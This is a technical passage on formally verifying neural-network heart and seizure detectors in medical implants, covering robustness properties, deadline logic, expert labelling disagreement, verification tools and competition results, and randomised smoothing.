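A proof of local robustness covers few of these changes. The main spike of an ECG can rise by a millivolt in about 40 milliseconds, or ten measurements at 250 a second, so shifting the window by one measurement changes the values on that slope by about 100 µV. Time shifts are still easy to check, because moving a window by up to half a second in either direction gives only 251 versions, and running the detector on all of them is a proof. Missing leads can be checked the same way. *TRACE* sets two of twelve leads to zero,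 choosing the pair at random for each recording, but a tester could try all 66 pairs. A real loose electrode may pick up mains hum or swing wildly instead of reading zero, which is harder to describe.

The closest example for gain, noise and drift comes from satellites. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which disturbances affect the measurements from a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn it. They chose random noise, a linear trend, missing data and a change of amplitude, then studied two networks with ten hidden units each. Changing the amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification. An ECG's amplitude can vary by more than that with breathing and posture, so the same weakness in a heart monitor would be serious.

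Longuet and colleagues could prove properties only of the networks, because nobody had designed the data processing that feeds them for verification. Medical detectors have a similar first stage, which can determine whether a disturbance affects the result. *TRACE* adds a 0.2 Hz drift to the signal after filtering, although the filter would have removed it. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports tests rather than proofs, and in them a filter removed almost all the drift. Random noise left that classifier's accuracy essentially unchanged until the noise reached about a sixteenth of the signal's power. At a quarter of the signal's power, accuracy fell for some kinds of beat, including ventricular ones.

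It makes sense to state the property for the signal at the electrode and verify the filter together with the network. Many filters are weighted sums, so a verification tool can treat them as another layer of the network.

Movement is the hardest disturbance to specify because no short formula describes it. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (2021) reports that electrode movement and motion harmed one kind of ECG network more than drift did. Engineers can record a real disturbance m and require f(x + a·m) ≥ τ for every a up to some maximum, but a proof of this covers only that recording.

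### Monotonicity

A larger ST shift should never lower the alarm score. Let b be an electrogram without a shift and t the shape of a moderate one:

f(b + αt) ≥ f(b + t) for every α from 1 to αₘₐₓ

A network that learned mostly from moderate shifts might recognise a small blockage and overlook a massive one. This property rules that out.

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, checked this formula for an airborne wildfire detector, with the strength of the fire's signal in place of the ST shift. They added a layer that computes b + αt from the single number α and feeds the result to the network. The tool then had to search a range of values for α instead of every possible image, and it settled each case in under five minutes. The same construction would work for an ECG if engineers had a reliable template t of how an occlusion changes a heartbeat.

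The formula compares each larger signal only with the moderate one. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 therefore passes, which is acceptable for an alarm with a threshold of 0.5. The formula also varies only the shift, so the Guardian's rule can satisfy it even though the rule suppresses alarms at high heart rates.

Refaeli and colleagues also tried to prove that the detector recognises every fire within a stated range of strength, position and optical blur. The closest medical equivalent is a proof that a detector recognises every ST shift between 100 and 500 µV, whatever its exact shape. The wildfire version was much harder to verify. The verification tool could not handle the manufacturer's formula for blur, so the researchers trained a second network to approximate it, and any proof applies to the approximation.

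### Detection within a deadline

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic: □ means "at all times" and ◇ means "at some time". With an interval in seconds attached, they can express a deadline:

□( □[0,L] event ⇒ ◇[0,T] alarm )

If an event lasts at least L seconds, the alarm must sound within T seconds of the event's start. This requirement guards against alarms that come too late to help. The minimum length L exempts episodes that end by themselves before anyone could act.

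If the Guardian's requirement refers to an "ST shift" instead of an "event", anyone can check the deadline by calculation. Counting from the start of each electrogram gave a delay of at most 150 seconds. But Angel Medical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* states that each electrogram is a ten-second recording. If the implant has to finish a recording before analysing it, the alarm can miss a 150-second deadline by several seconds.

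Current tools can readily handle deadlines for hand-written logic. *From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024) expresses the requirements in Boston Scientific's pacemaker specification in Duration Calculus, a logic for statements about how long conditions last. A device can also check deadlines as it runs. *On the Similarities of Aircraft and Humans* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues) gives a simplified example for an implanted neurostimulator. A monitor computes how abruptly the brain signal changes and reports a "spike" when the average over 2 milliseconds exceeds the average over 2,000 seconds by a set amount. It then reports a fault if the device has not recognised a seizure within the same 2 milliseconds, or does not stimulate within a few milliseconds of recognising one.

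These timings are exact, but they apply to a spike, which is only a proxy for a seizure. For a learned detector, engineers can prove that if the network reports an event in three successive windows, the alarm sounds within T seconds. They have to measure how often the network reports three in a row during a real event.

### Bad signals and lost alarms

A detector with only two outputs must label even an unusable signal "event" or "no event". With a third output, "cannot judge", the specification can also require that if the signal stays unusable for T seconds, the wearer is notified within r more seconds.

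□( □[0,T] cannot judge ⇒ ◇[0,T+r] notice )

This formula addresses the danger that a patient takes silence to mean that all is well. The specification must also limit the total time the device spends without classifying anything, since a device that never classified anything would satisfy the formula.

Unusable signals are difficult to identify because a flat line can mean a loose electrode or a stopped heart, and ventricular fibrillation can look like noise. A rule that classed every flat or chaotic signal as "cannot judge" would hide the most dangerous events, so some devices test the contact separately by passing a small current through the electrodes. Engineers can prove that the device gives the notice whenever it enters the "cannot judge" state, but they need recordings to measure how often it enters that state wrongly.

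Delivery needs its own property. Every alarm must lead, within T seconds, to an acknowledgement by the person who should act or to a backup alarm beside the patient (∨ means "or"):

□( alarm ⇒ ◇[0,T] (acknowledged ∨ backup alarm) )

iRhythm's transmission limit would violate it. Without the backup, no wireless device could satisfy the property, because any radio link can fail. The Guardian has two routes from the start: the implant vibrates, and a pager-sized external unit beeps and flashes. Angel Medical Systems rules out the device for patients who cannot feel the vibration. Tools can check that the software never discards an alarm without starting the backup. Flat batteries, radio range and sleeping patients require physical tests.

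### Computing time, energy and updates

The detector must finish each window before the next one arrives, and it must not drain the battery early:

time(x) ≤ Tₘₐₓ and energy(x) ≤ Eₘₐₓ for every window x

Suppose an implant's battery holds 10,000 joules and must last three years, the minimum life that Angel Medical Systems gives for the Guardian. The battery can supply about 106 microwatts on average, or about 420 microjoules per four-second window, for sensing, radio and detector together.

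These bounds are among the easiest to check. A conventional network performs the same number of operations on every window, so engineers can count them and measure the resources they use on the chip. Software that runs an energy-intensive analysis only on suspicious beats saves energy on average, but its worst case is a patient whose every beat is suspicious. Runtime monitors can also have guaranteed limits. Baumeister and colleagues use a language restricted so that a tool can calculate a monitor's maximum memory in advance, and their example took 3 microseconds per input on an ordinary processor.

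The last property concerns updates. An average can improve while individual patients lose protection. If an old network finds 95 of 100 events and its replacement finds 97, the three that the replacement misses may all be among the 95. To exclude this around an event window x, engineers can require:

for every x′ within δ of x: f_old(x′) ≥ τ ⇒ f_new(x′) ≥ τ

Baninajjar and colleagues call this relation local implication and can prove it for some pairs of ECG and EEG networks. Their method checks a stronger condition, that the new network's margin in favour of the correct answer is at least as wide as the old one's. Neither condition guarantees that the new network will detect an event the old one missed.

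### Nobody can define the event itself

The property that matters most to patients is that the alarm sounds for every signal recorded during a heart attack or seizure. No tool can check this, because nobody can state formally which signals those are. Refaeli and colleagues note more generally that a learned network has no direct specification, since its behaviour comes from data. Baumeister and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that controllers based on experience or learning perform well but are nearly impossible to verify, and that those simple enough to verify perform poorly. The wildfire proofs show that tools can establish particular properties of a learned detector, but they do not supply the missing definition of a heart attack or seizure signal.

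In practice, expert labels take its place, and experts disagree. Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two experts agree and pₑ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two experts each find seizures in 2% of recordings and agree on 97% of all recordings. Chance alone would produce 96% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.97 for the same data.

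Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, cite earlier work that found a kappa of 0.34 for agreement on seizures. In their own study, five to seven experts read 604 EEGs recorded from hospital patients with a ten-electrode headband. The experts agreed on a recording's overall category about 70% of the time (AC1 of 0.67 to 0.68). The main question was whether a recording showed electrographic status epilepticus, meaning seizure activity that is prolonged or takes up much of an hour. When three experts decided by majority, they identified between 4 and 18 such recordings, depending on which three were chosen.

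At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but they agreed that the condition was absent in 580 of those and present in only two. Several authors work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and the algorithm under test. The company has an interest in this result because disagreement among experts makes it harder to count errors against the algorithm.

Other studies found both better and worse agreement:

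- Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, report 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus in 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes. If few of those recordings contained a seizure, much of this is agreement that nothing happened.
- In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, agreement on the number of seizures in 34 recordings was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The patients all had a particular kind of brain malformation, and a count does not test whether experts agree on when each seizure starts and ends.
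- For a wearable EEG with few electrodes, *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* gives kappas between 0.52 and 0.71 for pairs of experts. Their consensus found on average 61% of the seizures known from hospital monitoring, but all eight that ended in a convulsion.

The last result suggests that a specification for a convulsion alarm can rest on firmer labels than one for subtle seizures.

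### A complete rule can still be medically wrong

The Guardian's rule counts shifted beats and then shifted electrograms, so it needs no labels. A shift is defined exactly, as a change in the voltage difference between the ST segment and the PQ segment, which comes just before the beat's main spike. Engineers can write down the rule and this definition and prove that the software follows them.

Writing the rule out also exposes gaps in it. An electrogram counts as shifted only if it has six shifted beats, but at fewer than 30 beats a minute a ten-second recording contains at most five. The alarm would stay silent unless another part of the software covers slow rhythms. An occlusion of the right coronary artery can block conduction within the heart and slow the heart this much.

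Whether an ST shift means an occlusion is a medical question. Angel Medical Systems recorded electrograms in 14 patients while a balloon blocked an artery for two minutes, and the shifts were larger inside the heart than on the skin. This supports the claim that an occlusion produces a shift, but an alarm relies on a shift indicating an occlusion, and other conditions also shift the ST segment. Of 92 alarms in the ALERTS trial, Browning and colleagues counted 60 (65.2%) as confirmed, while the company counted 70 (76.1%). Both figures exclude 72 alarms, for reasons such as programming errors and patients not following instructions, so they are not comparable with the 25.8% that Gibson and colleagues reported.

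The ten disputed alarms came from five artery spasms, four cases of bundle branch block (a conduction fault that can shift the ST segment with no artery blocked) and one case of sleep apnoea. The reviewers did not blame the software for any of them. A spasm can deprive the heart muscle of blood, so whether that alarm was correct depends on what the device is meant to detect.

### Working without a full definition

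One response is to specify only part of the behaviour. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) does this for a network that doses a drug. The property is that the drug's concentration in the body is not rising when the network gives the next dose, and a tool proved it. Absorption and elimination rates are parameters, so the specification can be adapted to each patient. Together with equations for how the drug moves through the body, the property is enough to prove the main theorem about the whole system.

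No comparable equations connect a brain signal to a seizure. A partial specification for a detector can rule out particular failures, such as a score that falls as the ST shift grows, or cover only clear cases. For example, an engineer might require an alarm for any ventricular rhythm that stays above 250 beats a minute for ten seconds. A detector could satisfy every such property and still miss an unusual event.

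A second approach, which *VNN* takes, uses labelled examples as local specifications. The expert label on each window becomes a requirement for all signals within δ of that window. A proof for 1,000 windows covers 1,000 small neighbourhoods, and most new heartbeats will fall outside all of them. Wrong labels also become wrong requirements. If experts overlook a seizure, two-sided robustness requires the detector to raise no alarm anywhere in that neighbourhood. The one-sided form avoids this problem but still turns a wrongly marked seizure into a required false alarm. Using only windows on which all experts agree gives cleaner labels but leaves out borderline events, where a detector is most likely to fail.

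Engineers can also take rules from clinical guidelines. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society defines electrographic status epilepticus as ten minutes of continuous seizure activity, or seizures for at least 20% of an hour. A program can check both limits, but identifying seizure activity still takes judgement. The experts in the study by Alsherbini and colleagues had the definition on screen and still produced counts between 4 and 18. For heart attacks, the guideline thresholds apply to ECGs from the skin, so a manufacturer has to find and justify new ones for an electrogram inside the heart.

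Komp also investigates whether neural networks and large language models can extract formal rules from demonstrations by experienced clinicians. This would reduce the slow, error-prone work of writing rules by hand, but someone must still check that each extracted rule matches what the clinicians meant.

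## Proving that small signal changes cannot cause a miss

A change too small for a cardiologist to notice can make a neural network misread an ECG. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2020) demonstrated this for single-lead ECGs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that it looks the same to a person but the network labels it differently. The researchers kept their alterations smooth so that the altered trace still looked like an ordinary recording. They could also make new adversarial examples by combining and varying known ones, which suggests that the errors fill regions around a signal rather than occurring only at isolated points.

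Newer networks have the same weakness. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, describe ECG networks as highly accurate but fragile, especially under smooth changes that imitate the shape of a heartbeat.

### Attack and ordinary noise

Attacking a real sensor this way is harder than altering a file. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a signal generator that injected the changes into a sensor's readings. It altered the diagnosis in three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes. An implant would be harder still to reach this way because its electrodes are inside the body.

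For most patients, noise is a more realistic danger than an attack, but it does far less damage at the same size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 measurements, each with a weight of size w. An attacker who moves every measurement by δ in the harmful direction lowers the score by 1,000wδ. Noise that moves each measurement by δ in a random direction mostly cancels out, and typically changes the score by √1000·wδ, or about 32wδ. The noise would have to be about 32 times as large as the attack to have the same effect.

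This arithmetic helps to explain why barely visible, deliberately chosen noise ruined one ECG network's accuracy, while the classifier in *DeepArrhythmia* tolerated considerable random noise.

A robustness proof covers both attacks and noise because it holds for every change up to δ. This also makes it stricter than noise alone would require. A tool may refute robustness with a pattern that noise would practically never produce, so a failed proof is weak evidence that a patient will come to harm. But engineers cannot assume that noise in different measurements will cancel out, because some noise, such as mains hum, shifts many measurements in step.

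### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper. Its two hidden units and its score are:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.3

The device raises an alarm if s is above 0. Suppose the window (0.6, 0.2) is a recorded event. For this window, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.3 and s is 0.4, so the alarm sounds. Does it still sound whenever each input changes by at most δ?

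*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of this problem, in which a tool has to determine whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output. In this example, the permitted inputs are those within δ of (0.6, 0.2), and an output is unsafe if s is 0 or less.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step of the calculation. With δ = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. The alarm sounds only if the score is above 0, so this bound just fails to prove that it will sound.

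The bound is too pessimistic because it uses two values of x₂ at once. It sets x₂ to 0.3 to make h₁ small and to 0.1 to make h₂ small, and no single window has both. A method that keeps track of the inputs avoids this. Both sums stay positive throughout the range, so both ReLU units simply pass their sums on:

s = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.3 = 2x₁ − 0.8

The second input has cancelled out. Since x₁ is at least 0.5, the score is at least 0.2, and the alarm sounds for every window in the range.

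At δ = 0.3 the property is false. The input (0.3, 0.2) is now permitted, and it gives h₁ = 0.1, h₂ = 0 and a score of −0.2, so the device would miss the event.

A verification tool can return three verdicts. "Proved" means that no permitted input causes a miss. "Refuted" means that the tool found an input that does, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Inconclusive" means that the tool found no such input but its bounds were too loose to prove the property, so the detector may or may not be robust. An inconclusive result depends on the tool and its time limit as much as on the network.

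### Straight lines in place of ReLU

At δ = 0.1 the proof was easy because neither unit could switch off. At δ = 0.18, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −0.06 to 0.66, so the second unit is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Researchers call such a unit unstable, and unstable units make verification hard.

Linear relaxation handles an unstable unit by enclosing it between two straight lines. Write z for the unit's sum, with lowest value l and highest value u. On that range ReLU(z) never exceeds the line that joins its two end points:

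ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower line can be z or 0, because ReLU(z) is never smaller than either. The tool substitutes these lines backward through the layers until the bound on the score depends only on the inputs. This keeps the cancellation that interval arithmetic loses.

Whether the tool can prove the alarm can depend on which lower line it uses. If it takes h₂ ≥ z, the score is again at least 2x₁ − 0.8, which is at least 0.04 when δ is 0.18, so the tool proves the alarm. If it takes h₂ ≥ 0, it can show only that the score is at least x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, which can be as low as −0.26, so the result is inconclusive. DeepPoly, an influential method of this kind, chooses between the lines by a fixed rule that keeps the enclosed area small. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines step by step to improve the final bound.

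| δ | Lowest score by interval arithmetic | Lowest score by linear relaxation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Proved by both methods |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | Proved by relaxation only |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Proved by relaxation only |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Refuted by the input (0.3, 0.2) |

A cruder but very fast approach bounds how steeply the score can change. If moving every input by at most δ changes the score by at most Kδ, the decision is safe whenever the score is more than Kδ from the threshold. K is called a Lipschitz constant. In the small network it is 2, so a score of 0.4 is safe for any δ below 0.2. K is hard to compute exactly for a large network, so a common shortcut is to multiply the largest gains of each layer. For the small network, this gives 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves δ = 0.1 undecided, as interval arithmetic did.

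A single Lipschitz constant K can hold for every possible input, so a device in use could compare each new score with Kδ and flag any window whose decision a small disturbance might reverse. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) considers Lipschitz bounds for networks that interpret brain signals, and points out that the disturbance may be sensor noise or the failure of a whole channel. A failed channel can change the input by as much as the signal itself, and a bound for small changes is then of little use.

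### Splitting the problem into cases

Relaxation sometimes fails even when the property is true. Take a window without an event, (0.35, 0.15), in the same network, with δ = 0.04. This time the aim is to rule out a false alarm, so the tool needs an upper bound. The score at the window itself is −0.1. The first unit stays on, but the sum in the second ranges from −0.08 to 0.08, so the upper line is h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.04. Substituting it gives:

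s ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.51

The right-hand side can reach 0.02, which is inconclusive. The tool can now split the problem in two according to whether the second unit is on or off:

- If the unit is on, the score is 2x₁ − 0.8, which is at most −0.02.
- If the unit is off, the score is x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, which is also at most −0.02.

Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, so the device never raises a false alarm in this range. Splitting into cases removed the need for the upper line, which had introduced the error of 0.04.

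Branch and bound repeats this step. The tool computes bounds, splits an unstable unit if they are too loose, and computes bounds again for each half. It stops splitting a branch once the bounds show whether the property holds there. With enough time, it can decide every case for a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors. Exact solvers such as Marabou also treat each ReLU unit as either on or off, and search systematically for an assignment that violates the property. Completing the search without finding one proves the property.

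Verification is difficult because a window with 50 unstable units has up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The tool depends on its bounds to eliminate nearly all of them early. No method is likely to be fast for every network, because engineers can translate 3-SAT logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. A fast general verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

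### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition measures progress on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

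The results of the winner on five groups of problems show that size is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warning | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from sensor recordings | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
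| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | Not listed | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

The collision-warning problems once took between seconds and days. The winner now finishes most of them in about two seconds.

The aircraft-parts networks are the most similar to a heart or seizure detector. They are convolutional networks that read a window of sensor measurements, with 400 to 800 inputs compared with 1,000 in four seconds of ECG. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. These problems are easier than their input counts suggest, because the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs vary, while local robustness for an ECG lets all 1,000 vary at once. The VGG-16 problems also differ in how much of the input can change, from a single pixel to the whole image. Neither result shows that the tools could verify a manufacturer's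 own detector, and none of the competition's 30 groups of problems uses an ECG or EEG.

The last row of the table consists of cases chosen for being hard. Before selecting them, the organiser who proposed the group tried 60,000 robustness problems on the same six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Only 5% ran out of time overall, and 14% did on the worst network.

The competition results also suggest how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation once, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, while the winner produced 1,982. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the people who made several of the problem sets had removed problems that simple relaxation could already prove.

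### When a verification tool is wrong

Verifiers can also have errors. The competition's organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from an early version of Agate. The counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer traced many of its failures to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

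For a medical device, a false proof is much more dangerous than an invalid counterexample. An invalid counterexample takes an engineer some time to deal with, but running the network on it exposes the mistake, whereas a false proof provides no input to test. Some groups of problems are designed to catch false proofs. In one group, the makers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so any proof a tool claims for those problems must be false. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty in that group.

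The vision transformer problems had no such safeguard. Their makers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the problems may not reveal unsound tools. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have had the better method, but the competition could not show whether its additional proofs were right.

Two developers built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but a manufacturer who relies on a proof for an implant needs more than a good competition record. One remedy is for the tool to write out its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Until that is routine, a manufacturer can at least run two independently written tools and investigate every disagreement.

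Most tools also reason about exact arithmetic, while the chip in the device rounds its results.

### Making a network easier to verify

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its units become unstable, without changing what it computes. On a group of problems that included such rewritten networks, the winner proved all 96 true properties and SuperSimple proved 28.

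*VNN*, which Anahita Baninajjar, Ahmed Rezine and Amir Aminifar presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, uses the same fact in the opposite direction. Its method starts with a trained network and replaces the weights, one layer at a time, with a sparser set in which many are zero.

For each layer they solve a linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear conditions. A linear program cannot count nonzero weights, so the usual substitute is to minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The conditions keep the network's decisions unchanged on a set of recorded windows. Working on a single layer keeps the problem linear, because the layer's inputs are then known and each of its sums depends linearly on the weights to be chosen.

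Sparse weights help because every weight passes uncertainty on. If each input can move by δ, a unit's sum can vary over a range of width

2δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For weights of 2 and −1 and a δ of 0.1, the range is 0.6 wide. Removing the second weight narrows it to 0.4. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, so fewer units are unstable, and the two lines are closer together for the units that are still unstable.

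The researchers tested the method on 23 seizure networks, each for one person, and 14 arrhythmia networks. They ran their own group's verifier, which uses linear programming and comes from *SafeDeep* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023), and also ran Marabou with a time limit.

| | Seizures (CHB-MIT) | Arrhythmias (MIT-BIH) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 23 | 14 |
| Largest δ (scaled units) | 0.01 | 0.2 |
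| Accuracy of the original networks | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy of the sparse networks | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest gain in verified windows | 24-fold | 34-fold |

These gains are ratios, and a large ratio can come from a small starting share. No network can have more than 100% of its windows verified, so a 24-fold gain means that the tool had verified at most 4.2% of the seizure windows for the original networks at that δ. For arrhythmias the limit is 2.9%. The starting shares may have been much lower. On a collection of handwritten digits, the same study reports a 76-fold gain, from 0.5% to 38%. If the seizure networks had also started at 0.5%, a 24-fold gain would have brought them to 12%, with 88% of windows still unproved.

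These are also the largest gains at any δ. The ratio tends to peak where the tool proves almost nothing about the original network, so we can infer little from it about smaller values of δ, where both networks may do well.

For seizures, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% in the sparse networks, which means 175 wrong windows in every 1,000 instead of 143. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so the 32 additional errors could be mostly false alarms, which would be a nuisance, or mostly missed seizures. A manufacturer using the method has to compare sensitivity before and after making the networks sparse. For arrhythmias, accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that the original networks contained unnecessary weights.

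The gain in verified windows may come partly from easier proofs and partly from a safer network. Some of the newly verified windows may have been just as robust in the original network, where the tool's bounds were too loose to prove it. The sparse network is no safer on those windows, but an assessor now knows that it is safe there. On other windows, smaller weights may have made the network less sensitive to noise. The verified share alone cannot separate the two effects. An exact solver can if it finishes, because it leaves no windows undecided.

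A better verifier could also reduce the need to change the network. The tools of 2026 can resolve many problems that a single relaxation cannot, and a detector for a low-power device is small compared with VGG-16. These tools might therefore prove far more about the original seizure and arrhythmia networks without reducing their accuracy.

*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision Making*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from Lund University, works on both approaches. It tightens the relaxation one layer at a time without going through every pattern of on and off units, and it develops transformations that make networks easier to verify. It also identifies a privacy risk in personal networks like the 23 for seizures. Making such a network robust can cause it to encode patterns that identify the patient, and an outsider can then infer whose data it was trained on without seeing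 the data.

### Training for robustness from the start

Engineers can include the bounds in a network's training instead of altering the finished network, so that training favors weights that a tool can verify. The hard image classifiers in the 2026 competition were trained this way, and their results show that it can reduce accuracy. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved robustness for 35.5%.

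These are photographs with ten possible labels, and an ECG detector with two labels may lose less accuracy. But a loss still matters in a device that has to catch lethal events. If a detector finds 99% of events in noise-free signals without robust training and 95% with it, the training adds four misses per 100 events, while the disturbances it protects against might have caused fewer than four. A manufacturer can justify robust training only by estimating how often disturbances of size δ would cause a miss.

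### Randomised smoothing

Unlike all the methods so far, randomised smoothing does not use the network's internals, and it works for a network of any size or design. The device makes many copies of the window, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority decision.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the exact guarantee for noise with a normal distribution. For a detector with two outputs, the majority decision cannot change as long as the total change to the window is smaller than

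R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is the probability that the network still reports an event with that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all measurements.

Suppose σ is 50 µV and the network recognises the event in 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 116 µV. If the change is concentrated in ten measurements, as in a spike lasting 40 milliseconds, each can move by 37 µV. If it spreads evenly over all 1,000 measurements, each can move by only 116/√1000, or 3.7 µV, which is less than the 5 µV resolution of the MIT-BIH recordings. Smoothing therefore gives useful protection against brief artefacts but very little against noise that affects the whole window.

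The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the device or its maker has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies to the majority decision, not the network alone, so the device has to run the vote during operation.

That rules it out for most implants. If a battery allows 420 microjoules per window for everything the device does, 1,000 runs of the network would have to use less than 0.42 microjoules each. Jia and Liao also consider the repeated runs too slow for real-time monitoring. They propose training ECG networks to rely on the shape of the heartbeat and ignore artefacts, and report that a single run of a network trained this way matches the certified robustness of smoothing. But the smoothing theorem covers only the majority vote, so a device that runs the network once would need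 a separate proof.

Smoothing suits the neural networks that Medtronic and Abbott use to sort episodes on a server. A server has ample power, and a few seconds of delay hardly matter for an episode that a clinician may read hours later. A vote among noisy copies of the signal could guard against a small artefact causing the filter to discard a true episode.

### From verified windows to missed events

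Verified robustness is a percentage of windows, and an assessor needs to know what the other windows contain. Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 recorded event windows and obtains these results at its chosen δ:

| Result | Windows |
|---|---|
| Detected, and robustness proved | 40 |
| Detected, and robustness refuted | 10 |
| Detected, result inconclusive | 45 |
| Missed even without a disturbance | 5 |

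The verified robustness is 40%, so the detector misses at most 60 of the 100 windows under the worst disturbance of size δ for each window. It misses at least 15, because it misses five without any disturbance and ten more have a known counterexample. A better verification tool would narrow this range without any change to the device. A manufacturer who publishes only the 40% hides whether the other 60 windows are mostly unproved or mostly known failures.

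An alarm usually depends on several windows, so proving robustness for one is usually not enough. If the device needs three positive windows in a row and the event lasts exactly three, the tool must prove robustness for all of them. If 40% of windows are verified and the results are independent, this happens for 0.4³, or about 6%, of such events. In practice, the results are not independent because windows from the same event resemble each other. Longer events also contain more runs of three. The manufacturer should therefore count the recorded events that contain at least one fully verified run, rather than individual verified windows.

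Although the proof for each window is certain, the percentage is a test result that depends on which patients and events are in the recordings. It applies to new patients only as far as they resemble the recorded ones. This problem is worse for a personal seizure network, which needs recordings of that person's own seizures. If a new drug or injury changes the pattern of their seizures, the detector may miss every new one, even though the earlier proofs remain mathematically correct.

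Local implication, which Baninajjar and colleagues use to compare two versions of a network, is also limited to the neighbourhoods of recorded windows. A larger δ would not remove this limit, because a δ large enough to connect two ordinary heartbeats would also include changes that turn a normal ST segment into one that indicates a heart attack.

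## Checking the version of the network that runs on the device

A robustness proof applies to one set of weights and usually assumes exact arithmetic. The detector in an implant seldom meets both conditions. Engineers shrink the trained network to fit the implant's memory and battery, the chip rounds its results, and a compiler translates the network into machine code. Later, a memory fault can change a weight, or the manufacturer may send an update. Any of these changes can make the detector miss an event it would have caught, even though the proof still holds for the original network.

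### Compact networks

Pruning, quantisation and distillation each produce a compact network. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, so the device can skip them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the original.

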